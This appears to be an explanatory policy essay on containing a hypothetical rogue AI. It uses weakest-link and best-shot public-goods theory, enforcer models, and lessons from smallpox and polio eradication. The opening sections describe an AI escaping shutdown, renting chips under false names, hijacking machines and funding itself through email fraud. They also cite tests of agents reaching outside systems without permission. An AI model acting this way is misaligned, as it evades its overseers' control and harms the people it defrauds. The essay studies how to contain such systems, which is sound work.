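# Containing a Rogue AI: Turning a Weakest-Link Problem into a Best-Shot One through an Enforcer

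## What are weakest-link and best-shot problems, and what does isolating an AI require?

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the wishes of its developers and operators and that they can no longer shut down. It would still run on physical machines, which need chips, electricity, repairs and someone to pay the bills. Isolating the AI means denying it these things. A host is any state, firm, group or person that supplies them, knowingly or not.

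Suppose a rogue AI is running on chips it has rented under false names and on others it has hijacked. Most governments agree to cut it off. Cloud companies close its accounts, banks freeze its money and police take its servers offline. One government refuses, perhaps because the AI does profitable work there, and lets it keep a single data centre. The AI keeps running and can still reach every country that expelled it over the internet, so the cooperating governments have failed to isolate it despite their efforts.

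Economists call this a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's protection equals the smallest effort made by any party. In a best-shot problem, everyone's protection equals the largest effort made by any one party, so a single capable party can protect everyone. An enforcer is a state or coalition that can compel a host to withdraw support, or can cut off the AI itself. The hope is that with an enforcer, isolation would depend on the strongest party instead of the weakest.

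The case is hypothetical, but parts of it have happened. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes tests in which AI agents reached outside systems without permission. One of them tried to obtain money along the way and failed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed the risk of rogue deployments inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

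### What a rogue AI needs, and from whom

Large AI systems depend on industrial infrastructure. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) lists power, cooling, water, optical connections and the electrical grid as the constraints that now shape AI's growth, with data centres drawing tens to hundreds of megawatts per site. Those figures describe sites that train large models or serve many users. A rogue AI that did no more than persist could run a few copies of itself on a small part of one such site, which would make it easier to hide and cheaper to host. It would still need the same kinds of infrastructure, in smaller amounts.

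| Need | Who usually supplies it | When a cut would take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chips to run on | Cloud companies that rent them out; owners of private or hijacked machines | At once, if the owner switches the machine off |
| Replacement chips | Chip designers, a few manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan, dealers, smugglers | Slowly, as the existing chips fail |
| Electricity | Utilities, grid operators, owners of on-site generators | At once, or when the backup fuel runs out |
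| Cooling | Data-centre operators, water utilities, equipment makers | Soon, on a densely packed site |
| Network access | Telecoms carriers, internet providers, satellite operators | At once for its dealings with the world, though the program itself keeps running |
| Money | Banks, payment firms, cryptocurrency exchanges, paying customers, victims of theft | When the next bill falls due |
| Labour | Technicians, electricians, couriers, people who sign contracts and open accounts | At the next breakdown, or the next task that needs hands |

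The AI needs all of these together, so completely cutting off any one of the essential ones would be enough. That means nobody anywhere can be supplying it. Losing electricity or cooling would have the fastest effect, but nearly any country can provide both from its own resources. Replacement chips come from far fewer places, but a host with a stock of working machines could do without new ones for some time.

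How long AI systems will need humans is disputed. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, set out what an AI population would need to keep itself going if every human died. It would need robots to maintain the power supply and the buildings, and later its own quartz mines, wafer plants, chip-etching machines and power stations. Cotra wrote that AI systems clearly could not do this at the time, but that such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, debated the forecast with Cotra later that year in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* Lee put the chance at under 10 per cent within twenty years and gave a median of fifty years. Lee's reasons were mostly physical. Robot hands fall well short of human ones, robots break down too often to be cheap, and chip plants rely on knowledge that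 nobody has written down. Lee thought that if every semiconductor worker vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants.

The part of that debate more useful for isolation concerns a halfway stage, in which an AI directs people without special training through cameras and earpieces. Cotra suggested that a few thousand people, working alongside millions of robots, might sustain an AI population of reasonable size. Lee thought it would take millions of people at least, because the work is spread across many places and a mine in Chile, for example, needs someone on site. If Lee is right, no small host could keep an AI supplied indefinitely, and isolation would only have to last until the machines wore out. One willing country might be enough if Cotra's estimate is correct. Both estimates, however, are for an AI population that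 maintains and expands itself, whereas a few copies on existing machines need only a handful of technicians.

An AI's dependence on human-controlled resources can also shrink in stages as machines take over more of the supply chain, according to *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026), which considers machine-run industry in space. Meanwhile, people may come to rely on the AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that where finance, medicine or logistics run through an AI system, an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical access to switch it off but have no workable alternative. Independent fallback systems and rehearsed handovers make switching it off less disruptive. A port or hospital network that can no longer work without the AI is also a weak link, even if it is not hostile to anyone.

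### Three ways of combining efforts

Successfully isolating a rogue AI is a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone, whether or not they helped provide it. A country that did nothing would be as safe from the AI as the countries that isolated it. The classic example of a public good is the lighthouse, which Whiteside (2009) repeats in *Why Cooperate?*, a review of a book by the economist Scott Barrett. One ship's use of the light leaves just as much for the next, and the keeper cannot hide it from ships that have not paid. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives disease eradication and a low risk of world war as international examples.

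Economists had traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone puts in. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer, of the University of California, Los Angeles, pointed out that efforts can combine in other ways. Write g₁, g₂, …, gₙ for the efforts of n parties and G for the protection that all of them receive. Then the three rules are:

- Sum: G = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ
- Minimum, or weakest link: G = min(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ)
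- Maximum, or best shot: G = max(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ)

The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates all three cases with a city under attack. If the city's safety depends on the strength of one wall, and that strength depends on the builders' total labour, their efforts add up. If the wall varies in height and the enemy comes over at the lowest point, only the height at that point matters. If the city has several walls, only the highest one matters.

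Hirshleifer illustrated weakest-link problems with a low-lying island called Anarchia, an example Brooks retells in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. Each inhabitant builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast and chooses its height. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods the whole island, so if one inhabitant builds to three metres and a neighbour to only one, the extra two metres are wasted.

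Free riding, which means enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it, does not work on Anarchia, because an islander who skimps drowns with the rest. But islanders may still fail to contribute if they doubt that others will. Brooks reproduces a textbook game in which each of two parties can give up 1 to contribute, and each receives 2 only if both do. If both contribute, each comes out 1 ahead. A party that contributes alone loses 1, and a party that does nothing gets 0. Contributing is therefore the right choice only for a party that expects the other to contribute, so it is stable for both to contribute and also for neither to.

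*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports laboratory experiments in which, as the theory predicts, free riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule. This is encouraging for isolation only to the extent that states resemble the players. The players all stood to gain from the public good, whereas a host that earns money from the AI may prefer isolation to fail.

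In Varian's model, party i values success at vᵢ, bears a cost cᵢ for each unit of effort xᵢ, and chooses its effort to maximize P(G)vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ, where P(G) is the probability that the system holds. Under the weakest-link rule, no party gains by making more effort than the party with the lowest ratio of value to cost, vᵢ/cᵢ, is willing to make, so that party determines everyone's security. If the parties are identical, adding more of them doesn't make the system less reliable, and the best stable outcome is also the best one for the group, whatever its size. If their costs differ, the system becomes less reliable as it grows, because each new member raises the chance that at least one has a very high cost.

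The difficulty of isolating an AI therefore depends more on how much states differ than on how many there are. A poor state without trained investigators has a low ratio because its costs are high, while a state that the AI is making rich has a low ratio because it places little value on success. Help with equipment and staff would raise the ratio in the poor state, a payment might raise it in the rich one, and an enforcer would try to make both ratios matter less.

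Brooks doubts that Anarchia illustrates the weakest-link rule, since an islander who distrusts the neighbours can build a dyke around their own plot. Suppose two owners split a square island down the middle. Each owner's coast is as long as two sides of the square, and the inner boundary is as long as one more. Complete private protection therefore needs a dyke half as long again as the owner's share of the common one, and it works whatever the neighbour does. Brooks finds the same problem in other stock examples. Wartime convoys supposedly moved at the speed of the slowest ship, but when a ship had engine trouble the rest left it behind.

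A state could build something like that inner dyke against a rogue AI running elsewhere by hardening its banks and power grid, filtering network traffic from the host's territory and punishing citizens who carry out tasks for the AI. These measures would not protect it from an engineered disease released abroad or a war the AI helped start. Isolation is most clearly a weakest-link problem where the harm crosses borders by itself.

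Protection also need not fall all the way to the level of the lowest effort. Cornes and Hartley (2007) treat Hirshleifer's minimum and maximum as the ends of a range, with "weaker link" and "better shot" cases in between. Isolating an AI is probably a weaker-link problem. An AI with one host has fewer copies, less money and fewer people to help it than an AI that operates everywhere, so the cooperating states' efforts still provide some protection. How much they provide depends on the damage a small, isolated AI could do, which nobody can yet estimate with much confidence.

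The standard example of a best-shot problem is defence against an asteroid. One successful interception protects everybody, as the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond explains in *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015). *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, in the magazine Resources, argues that with human extinction at stake, a single country would find it worth deflecting the asteroid alone, without any international agreement. The Richmond Fed article is more guarded, because the temptation to leave the job to someone else can be even stronger for best-shot goods. The AI case also differs in that an enforcer would have to act against a host that wants to keep the AI, whereas nobody has a stake in keeping an asteroid on course.

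### The odds of universal cooperation

Suppose 200 parties, roughly the number of states in the world, must all refuse to host a rogue AI, and each refuses with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that all of them refuse is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13, and on average two become hosts. If each refuses with probability 0.95, the probability that all refuse drops to about 1 in 28,500. For a 90 per cent chance that all refuse, each party would have to refuse with a probability of about 0.9995.

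These odds can also discourage parties that are willing to contribute. In the textbook game, contributing makes sense only for a party that thinks success more likely than not. In a 200-player version, if each of a party's 199 counterparts has a 0.99 chance of contributing, the chance that they all do is 0.135. The party would give up 1 for an average return of 0.27. Under the best-shot rule, having many parties improves the odds. If each of 200 parties had a 1 per cent chance of stopping the AI on its own, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 0.87.

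Independence is a strong assumption, and probably too pessimistic for states, which copy their allies and respond to the same pressures. If all 200 always made the same choice, the chance of unanimity would be 0.99. But the 200 includes only states, and firms, criminal groups and individuals could also act as hosts. The AI would also search for a willing host rather than pick one at random.

A result in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) suggests how such a search affects the odds. It covers games in which a defender and an attacker spread limited budgets over several fronts, and the defender must hold every front while the attacker needs only one. In equilibrium, the defender does exactly as well as it would on a single front against an attacker with its budget multiplied by the number of fronts. If the defender's budget is X, the attacker's is Y and there are n fronts, the defender's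 chance of holding them all is X/(2nY) when X is below nY, and 1 − nY/(2X) otherwise. With equal budgets and 200 fronts, that chance is 1 in 400. The defender needs 200 times the attacker's budget for an even chance, and 1,000 times for a 90 per cent chance.

The world's governments could probably outspend a newly escaped AI by more than that. But the formula applies to a single defender who controls the whole budget and can spend it on any front, whereas the 200 governments have separate treasuries and police forces.

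### Where AI safety work falls under the rules

Blomquist and colleagues sort AI safety work by the same rules. They put shared standards for assessing AI systems under the sum, which they call aggregate effort. They compare this to controlling ozone-destroying chemicals, which required both producing and consuming countries to take part. Basic safety capabilities and monitoring fall under the weakest link. Every jurisdiction where anyone develops or deploys AI needs them, because unsafe development in one place could endanger all the others. Research breakthroughs are best shots. If one group finds a better method of formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified, everyone can use it.

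These categories overlap. In discussing aggregate effort, the paper warns of "regulatory flight", in which developers move to countries with less burdensome rules. A standard that developers can escape this way behaves much like a weakest-link problem, because the laxest country can undermine it. Like monitoring, isolating a rogue AI would be a weakest-link problem for the same reason.

For weakest-link tasks, Blomquist and colleagues suggest giving priority to basic capabilities everywhere, which accepts the minimum rule and tries to raise the minimum. A separate passage comes closest to the idea of an enforcer. It discusses "privileged groups", the economist Mancur Olson's term for parties with enough resources and enough at stake to supply a public good whatever others do. They write that great powers might treat AI safety this way, though uncoordinated action by each could also feed a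 race between them. They do not explain how a task might change from one type to another. One great power's effort can be enough to produce a research breakthrough, but it cannot secure isolation unless that power can also change what the weakest party does.

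## What would turn the isolation of an AI into a best-shot problem?

A single host can defeat isolation only if it can meet the AI's needs by itself. If the AI needed more than a small host could supply, a few small hosts that refused to cooperate would do little harm, and governments could concentrate on the large suppliers. Isolation would then be a threshold problem, in which the AI would have what it needed once the hosts' combined supplies passed a certain level.

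### How many hosts does an AI need?

Isolation is much more likely to succeed if the AI needs several hosts at once. In the earlier example of 200 parties that each refuse with probability 0.99, the chance of success is 13 per cent if one host is enough, 40 per cent if the AI needs two, and 95 per cent if it needs five.

How much hardware an AI needs depends on what it is doing. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments will still be able to halt AI development if they later decide to. Barnett notes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI work) to train but can then run on only a few. The weights of the largest openly available models (the numbers that make up the trained system) take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A small company or a criminal group could run a model of that size. The weakest-link premise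 therefore holds for an AI that only has to survive.

Training a more capable successor is harder, since few parties have the 10,000 suitable chips it takes. But this threshold is falling. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a training run that now takes 10,000 chips would take about 370 in three years. At the fastest, it would take about 170 after one year.

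A rogue AI could also combine chips from many small suppliers. METR (2024) found no decisive barrier to rogue agents multiplying until they could do the work of thousands or even millions of people. It calculated that 5 per cent of the market in business email scams would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, though money had at first looked like an obstacle. An AI with that income could rent chips in many places without relying heavily on any one of them.

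Barnett treats uncooperative states as a threshold problem too. Diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to manage a small number of them, but not if together they held too many untracked chips. Barnett is writing about a ban on training dangerous models, which is easier to enforce than isolation because training takes far more chips.

Governments might therefore stop a rogue AI from growing and still fail to get rid of it. To stop its growth, they would need cooperation from the few parties with very large numbers of chips and some control over the total that everyone else holds, but getting rid of it would require everyone's cooperation. Conversion would matter most for this second task. It means changing capacities, payments or powers so that the outcome depends on the strongest party instead of the weakest.

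### When partial isolation helps

Between these cases lies the weaker-link problem, in which the smallest effort counts most but larger efforts still count for something. Cornes and Hartley use one formula for the whole range:

G = (β₁g₁^ρ + β₂g₂^ρ + … + βₙgₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Each β is the weight of one party's effort, and ρ (rho) sets how much a small effort lowers the result. When ρ is 1, protection is the weighted sum of the efforts. The formula approaches the minimum effort as ρ falls towards minus infinity and the maximum as ρ rises towards infinity. Suppose three parties make efforts of 1, 0.9 and 0.2, each with a weight of one third. Protection is then 0.70 when ρ is 1, 0.42 when ρ is −1 and 0.25 when ρ is −5, compared with 0.2 under the weakest-link rule.

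A weaker-link problem gives better protection than a weakest-link problem for the same efforts, but the parties may make less effort. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, describe a game in which each of two parties can contribute zero, one or two units, at a cost of 2 per unit. If both contribute two units, each receives a benefit of 8 and comes out 4 ahead. But a party that cuts back to one unit still receives 6.5 and comes out 4.5 ahead, so the arrangement is unstable. In the only stable outcomes (leaving aside those in which the parties choose at random), one party contributes a single unit and the other contributes nothing. The contributor comes out 1 ahead and the free rider 3 ahead.

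This happens because a single unit from one party is worth 3 to both. In another version of the game it is worth only 2, and full contributions from both sides are stable. So states have more reason to leave the work to others when partial isolation gives good protection. They have more reason to match one another if it gives hardly any, though one holdout then does more damage.

Arce and Sandler classify enforcing treaties against smuggling as a weaker-link problem, and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons as a better-shot one, in which the largest effort counts most. Isolating an AI resembles both, since both involve stopping uncooperative parties from getting or passing on something dangerous. Which type it is closer to depends partly on whether some party is strong enough to act against the others.

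### Three ways to deal with a reluctant party

Suppose successful isolation is worth 3 to a party and doing its share would cost it 10, including any income from the AI it would give up. It will refuse even if it expects everyone else to cooperate. There are three ways to change that. Capacity-building gives the party equipment, staff or skills. A side payment gives it money or some other benefit in return for cooperating. An enforcer can either punish the party or do the job itself.

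| Remedy | What it changes | What it would take here | Whose effort then sets the level of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity-building | The cost of cooperating falls | A cost below 3 instead of 10 | The weakest party's, though it is now higher |
| Side payment | The gain from cooperating rises | A payment of more than 7 | The weakest party's, though it is now higher |
| Punishment by an enforcer | Refusing becomes expensive | An expected penalty of more than 7, such as an even chance of losing 15 | The enforcer's, if every host gives in |
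| Direct action by an enforcer | The party's choice stops mattering | Nothing from the party itself | The enforcer's, wherever it can act |

Capacity-building suits a party that wants to cooperate but can't, such as a government with no investigators able to trace rented chips. It does little for a party whose cost of 10 is mostly lost income, since training the police doesn't replace the money. A side payment can replace that income, but the host can still change its mind or ask for more.

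Isolating an AI becomes a best-shot problem, in which the outcome depends on the strongest party, only if an enforcer can cut off the AI's supplies without the host's consent. A single rich state might pay for every other state's equipment and buy off every holdout. Isolation would then depend heavily on that state's budget, but any recipient that failed to do its part could still undo the work of the rest. Punishment has a similar weakness. If a host puts up with sanctions and keeps the AI running, the outcome still depends on the weakest party.

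*Failed versus rogue states*, a 2015 Oxford University Press blog article, applies a related distinction to states. Failed states create weakest-link problems, because one government that cannot police its territory can shelter a terrorist group that threatens everyone. Rogue states, which reject international norms, more often create best-shot problems, because one great power or a small coalition may be able to deal with them. The article argues that failed states are the harder problem on average, because many countries would need help and the total cost could be prohibitive. It adds that the state best able to confront a rogue state may lack the political will.

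A rogue AI could find hosts both under a government that openly shelters it and in a country where nobody is in a position to notice it. The article's reasoning supports relying on an enforcer in the first case, provided the enforcer is strong enough to overcome that government's defences. The support is weaker in the second case, because an enforcer has to find the AI before it can act.

### The limits of reach

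An invented example shows what an enforcer adds. Let xᵢ be the degree to which party i withholds support from the AI, from 0 for full support to 1 for none. An enforcer of strength e can make up the shortfall of any party within its reach, so each such party counts as the larger of xᵢ and e. Protection equals the smallest of the resulting figures. If the enforcer can reach everyone, that gives:

G = minᵢ max(xᵢ, e)

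Suppose three parties withhold support to degrees 1, 0.9 and 0.2. Without an enforcer, protection is 0.2. An enforcer with a strength of 0.8 raises the third figure to 0.8 and leaves the other two unchanged, so protection rises to 0.8. Capacity-building or a side payment could instead raise the third party's own effort to 0.8, but someone would have to do this again for every other party that fell short. An enforcer that can reach everyone guarantees at least 0.8 however many fall short, as long as it can deal with them all at once.

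If the enforcer cannot reach the third party, that party's figure goes back to 0.2, and so does everyone's protection. Raising the enforcer's strength from 0.8 to 1 would make no difference, because the weakest link is now the place it cannot reach. A bigger army or budget helps only if it extends that reach.

Another measure of reach is the share of possible hosts that an enforcer can find and stop. In the earlier example, 200 parties each refuse with probability 0.99, and the chance of complete isolation without an enforcer is 13 per cent. That chance rises to 37 per cent if the enforcer stops half of the parties that become hosts, 82 per cent if it stops nine in ten, and 90 per cent if it stops 19 in 20. If each party refuses with probability only 0.95, the enforcer must stop 99 hosts in 100 to reach the same 90 per cent.

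These figures are probably too optimistic, because the hosts an enforcer misses would not be a random sample. A state with nuclear weapons or a powerful ally is harder to coerce, so it can refuse to cooperate at less risk. An AI would also have reason to prefer hosts beyond the enforcer's reach. An enforcer that could stop 95 per cent of the world's states from hosting the AI might therefore still fail to contain it, because the remaining states would be the most likely to host it.

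### Waiting for someone else to act

Successfully turning the problem into a best-shot one brings back free riding, which the weakest-link rule discourages. In the three-party example, with an enforcer of strength 0.8 that can reach everyone, the first two parties could stop making any effort and protection would still be 0.8, though the enforcer would have more to do. If several states were strong enough to be the enforcer, each would prefer that another do it.

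The experiments by Harrison and Hirshleifer show how such waiting works in practice. In some games the players contributed in turn, and in others they made sealed bids at the same time. In the two-player best-shot game that the economist David Levine describes in *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?*, one player chose a contribution, the other saw it and then chose, and both received a benefit that depended only on the larger contribution. The first two columns below give the amounts Levine reports, and the other two follow from them.

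| Larger contribution | Benefit to each player | Net gain to a player who pays it alone | Net gain to the two players together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| $1.64 | $1.95 | $0.31 | $2.26 |
| $3.28 | $3.70 | $0.42 | $4.12 |
| $4.10 | $4.50 | $0.40 | $4.90 |
| $6.50 | $6.60 | $0.10 | $6.70 |

A player who expects no help does best by contributing $3.28, for a net gain of 42 cents. The player who moves first can do much better by contributing nothing, because the second player then has good reason to pay the $3.28, and the first collects $3.70 for free. Harrison and Hirshleifer's players did more or less this when they took turns, closely matching the theory. With sealed bids, they got only part of the way to the predicted result.

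In a 1992 variation that Levine also describes, Prasnikar and Roth kept each player in the same position, first or second, for all ten games. When both players knew that they faced the same payoffs, the first mover contributed nothing in any of the last eight games. When they knew only their own payoffs, one of them still usually paid the $3.28, but in more than half of those games the first mover paid it. A first mover who pays straight away never finds out that the second mover would have paid.

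Governments considering action against a rogue AI would be somewhere between these two conditions, because each would have only a rough idea of how much the others feared it. Some might therefore act when they could have waited. The real case is also harder than the experiments, in which the second player knew that nobody else was left to pay. States can keep waiting for one another while the AI makes more copies of itself.

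The last column of the table shows that the two players together gain most from a contribution of $6.50, but a player looking after its own interests stops at $3.28. An enforcer might likewise do only enough to remove the threat to itself, leaving its neighbours less safe than they would have paid to be. Cornes and Hartley show that in some best-shot games a transfer between the players can settle who contributes and leave everyone better off. If the free rider in the game above offered the contributor $1 in return for contributing $6.50, the contributor would gain $1.10 instead of 42 cents, and the free rider would gain $5.60 instead of $3.70.

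States that are equally able to act also have to settle which of them will. Arce and Sandler call this problem the "curse of symmetry", a term they take from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In a simpler version of their weaker-link game, two parties each either contribute one unit or do nothing. If each privately tosses a coin to decide, there is a one-in-four chance that neither contributes, and each gains 1.5 on average. If they agreed to let a single coin toss decide which of them contributes, one always would, and the average gain would rise to 2. States could get a similar benefit by agreeing before an emergency whose turn it is to act.

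Without such an agreement, having more capable states can make inaction more likely. Suppose that n identical states could each stop the AI alone, and that a state acting would sacrifice half of what it gains from the AI being stopped. If they all act with the same probability, each is indifferent between acting and waiting only when there is a 50 per cent chance that none of the others will act. The probability that nobody acts is then (1/2)^(n/(n−1)), which is 25 per cent for two states and 42 per cent for five, and approaches 50 per cent as the number grows. Real states differ widely, which helps, because the state with the most to lose from the AI, or the least to sacrifice by acting, has a reason to go first.

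States would still wait for one another to act if the task were helping weak states instead of coercing hosts. Sandler (2016), in *Strategic Aspects of Difficult Global Challenges*, argues that weakest-link problems are less likely to be solved when countries differ in wealth, because someone has to bring the poorer ones up to standard and countries often wait for others to do it. If one rich state pays to train investigators in a poor country, every other rich state is safer too, so each has a reason to let another pay.

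### What promises and threats cost

A state deciding whether to go first will also consider what its method would cost. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that promises are expensive when they work, while threats are expensive when they fail. If a side payment persuades a host to give up the AI, the enforcer must pay it, and anything above the lowest sum the host would have accepted is wasted. If a threat persuades the host, the enforcer pays only for the forces or other means that made the threat believable, and a larger threat than necessary may cost nothing extra. But if the host defies the threat, the enforcer must either carry it out at its own expense or back down.

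Schelling showed that an enforcer can limit this risk by threatening only a chance of punishment. Suppose a host gains 1 if it keeps the AI and escapes punishment, loses X if the enforcer punishes it, and gets nothing if it gives up the AI. The host will give up the AI if the chance of punishment is greater than 1/(1 + X). If X is 9, any chance above 10 per cent is enough.

Suppose also that the enforcer gains 1 if the host gives in and loses 10 by carrying out the punishment, and that there is a one-in-five chance that the host will defy any threat. Threatening certain punishment has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.2 × 10, or −1.2, so the enforcer would do better to make no threat. Threatening a chance of punishment just above 10 per cent has an expected value of about 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 10, or 0.6. This smaller threat is worth making, although the host still keeps the AI in one case in five.

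In this calculation, punishing a defiant host only hurts both sides. But cutting the power to the host's data centre would also stop the AI running there, so an enforcer able to do that would have a reason to go ahead even after its threat had failed. A host that understood this would be more likely to believe the threat.

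## What did disease eradication show about helping the weakest party?

Threats are little use against a government that would gladly cut off a rogue AI but has nobody who could find it. Another remedy is to build the government's capacity, and the longest record of doing this comes from campaigns to eradicate disease. One campaign ended smallpox. Another has been working to end polio since 1988 and has not yet succeeded in two countries.

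### The critical vaccination level

A disease dies out in a population when each case leads to fewer than one new case on average. R₀ is the number of people one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. If a share p of the population is immune, each case leads to (1 − p)R₀ new cases, which falls to 1 when p reaches 1 − 1/R₀.

For polio, R₀ is about 6, so the critical level is 1 − 1/6, or about 83 per cent. For measles, R₀ can be more than twice as high, which puts the level above 90 per cent. These figures assume that the vaccine always works. If it failed in one person in five, each polio case would still cause about 1.2 new ones even if everybody were vaccinated.

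To eradicate a disease, every country has to immunise enough of its people; a high world average is not enough. If one country immunised everybody and another of the same size immunised 70 per cent, the average would be 85 per cent, but polio would keep spreading in the second. Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication*, therefore writes the condition for eradication as a weakest-link rule, min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) ≥ 1 − 1/R₀, where each p is the share of one country's population that is immunised. A country that has eliminated the disease also remains exposed until all the others have eliminated it. Smallpox, for example, returned to Botswana from South Africa after Botswana had eliminated it.

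### Why the last country may stop short

Barrett's 2003 model shows that coordination between countries isn't always enough under a weakest-link rule. Even if a country expects all the others to reach 83 per cent, it may not do so itself.

The model assumes identical countries. An unvaccinated person's risk depends partly on how many people at home are unvaccinated and partly on how many are unvaccinated abroad. The weight on the home population is α, so a low α means that the disease crosses borders easily. A country that vaccinates a share p of its people, while the others vaccinate a share q, has a yearly cost per head of:

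cp + bR₀(1 − p)[α(1 − p) + (1 − α)(1 − q)]

The first term is the cost of vaccination, c per person. The second is the cost of illness among the unvaccinated, where b is the scaled cost of an infection. Once every other country has eliminated the disease, the risk from abroad disappears. If the last country then eliminates it too, nobody needs to vaccinate again.

In an invented example, R₀ is 6, c is 6, b is 1, and countries discount future costs at 5 per cent a year. The table compares a disease for which home and foreign infections matter equally with one for which nearly all the risk comes from abroad.

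| | α = 0.5 | α = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Share each country vaccinates if it expects the disease to persist | 33% | 4% |
| Cost per head of living with the disease for ever, valued today | 93 | 116 |
| Cost per head of eliminating it, paid once | 5 | 5 |
| Cost per head to the last country if it does nothing, valued today | 60 | 4.8 |
| Does the last country finish the job? | Yes | No |

The first column has two stable outcomes, or equilibria. In one, every country vaccinates a third of its people and the disease persists. A country that vaccinated more would spend more than it saved, because infections would keep arriving from abroad. In the other, every country vaccinates 83 per cent and the disease is gone. All of them prefer this outcome and none has a reason to abandon it, so coordination is enough to reach it.

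In the second column, eradication is worth even more to everybody, yet it fails. By eliminating the disease, the other countries have already removed 96 per cent of the last country's risk. The remaining risk costs it 0.24 per head a year, or 4.8 in present value, and it won't pay 5 to avoid that because it ignores the benefit to everyone else. The others can't carry on without it either, because Barrett finds no equilibrium in which some of these identical countries eliminate the disease and others keep it.

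On these figures, the last country refuses only if α is below about 0.042, so the result shows that coordination can fail, not that it usually does. Barrett adds that air travel and trade have greatly lowered α over the past half-century. The model also differs from Hirshleifer's island, where free riding made no sense. Below the critical level, a country imports fewer infections when its neighbours vaccinate more, so it does best by vaccinating less.

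Coordination can also fail where, in theory, it should be easy. *The Corona-Pandemic* (Caparrós and Finus, 2020) describes an experiment in which each of eight players picks a number from 1 to 7, and the payoffs depend on the lowest number picked. If everybody picks 7, each earns 130. A player who picks 7 while somebody else picks 1 earns only 10, and picking 1 guarantees 70. As players repeated the game, the average pick fell below 2 and the lowest came close to 1. A small doubt about each of the other players is enough to cause this decline. Picking 2 instead of 1 raises a player's expected earnings only if there is a better than even chance that none of the seven others picks 1, so each of them must be about 91 per cent likely to pick a higher number.

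Other experiments that Caparrós and Finus cite got better results by lowering the cost of effort, which resembles capacity-building, or by adding financial incentives, which resemble side payments. They also point out that real countries, unlike Barrett's, have different costs and benefits. As in Varian's model, the least interested country then sets the level for all, unless the others compensate it for doing more.

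### How the smallpox campaign succeeded

Smallpox was an unusually good candidate for eradication because its R₀ was low, no animal carried it, and nearly everyone who caught it developed a visible rash. Barrett puts the ratio of benefits to costs at about 90 to 1.

Even so, governments almost failed to pay for smallpox eradication. The first budget, about 50,000 dollars for each country that needed a programme, passed the World Health Organization (WHO) by two votes. In the first seven years, donors together gave less than 200,000 dollars a year in cash. D. A. Henderson, the American doctor who led the campaign, later wrote that it had succeeded "by only the narrowest of margins". The failure of an earlier campaign against malaria explains some of the initial reluctance, but Barrett notes that contributions stayed small even after it was clear that the smallpox campaign could work.

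Most of the foreign help came as goods and people, which are harder to divert than cash. The Soviet Union, which had proposed the campaign in 1958, donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. The United States also gave vaccine and paid for its Centers for Disease Control to work with 20 countries in West and Central Africa. WHO helped poorer countries set up their own vaccine production and sent advisers to train local health workers, who did most of the vaccinating. The campaign cost about 300 million dollars, and the countries that still had smallpox paid roughly two thirds of it.

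The teams also found a method that needed less capacity. They searched for cases and vaccinated the people around each one, rather than relying only on mass vaccination. A country with few clinics could do this if outsiders helped it find outbreaks quickly.

The intensified campaign against smallpox began in January 1967, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. Some of the success was luck. The preface to the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) suggests that eradication may have been possible only because Sudan's long civil war paused. WHO had neither the means nor the authority to stop the fighting.

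The campaign used compulsion in its final stages in South Asia. In a 1995 article, the historian Paul Greenough documented health workers in India and Bangladesh intimidating local officials and vaccinating people who had refused. Some teams broke into houses at night and held people down. Greenough warned that such methods could turn the public against the next vaccination campaign.

The governments of both countries had agreed to the campaign, so no foreign state was acting as an enforcer against them. Even so, the best-known success of capacity-building relied partly on force. Vaccine and training made it possible to reach nearly everyone, and some teams used force on individuals and villages that still refused.

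### Why polio has lasted longer

Polio is harder to find than smallpox because it paralyses only about one in 200 of the people it infects. It can spread through a city before a doctor sees a case, so health workers test sewage for it.

The campaign has still achieved a great deal. Pakistan told the campaign's monitoring board that polio paralysed an estimated 20,000 children a year there in the early 1990s (State of Children, *Insecurity Hampers Polio Campaign, Watchdog Told*, 2026). Experts declared one of the three types of wild poliovirus eradicated in 2015 and another in 2019 (Sadigh, Akbar and colleagues, *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication*, 2022).

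The third type remains endemic in Afghanistan and Pakistan. *Taliban ban women from polio vaccination campaigns* (Rukhshana Media, 2026) reports that by early December 2026, WHO had confirmed 50 cases that year in Afghanistan, up from 21 in 2025, and 10 in Pakistan, down from 31. The two countries' combined total rose from 52 to 60.

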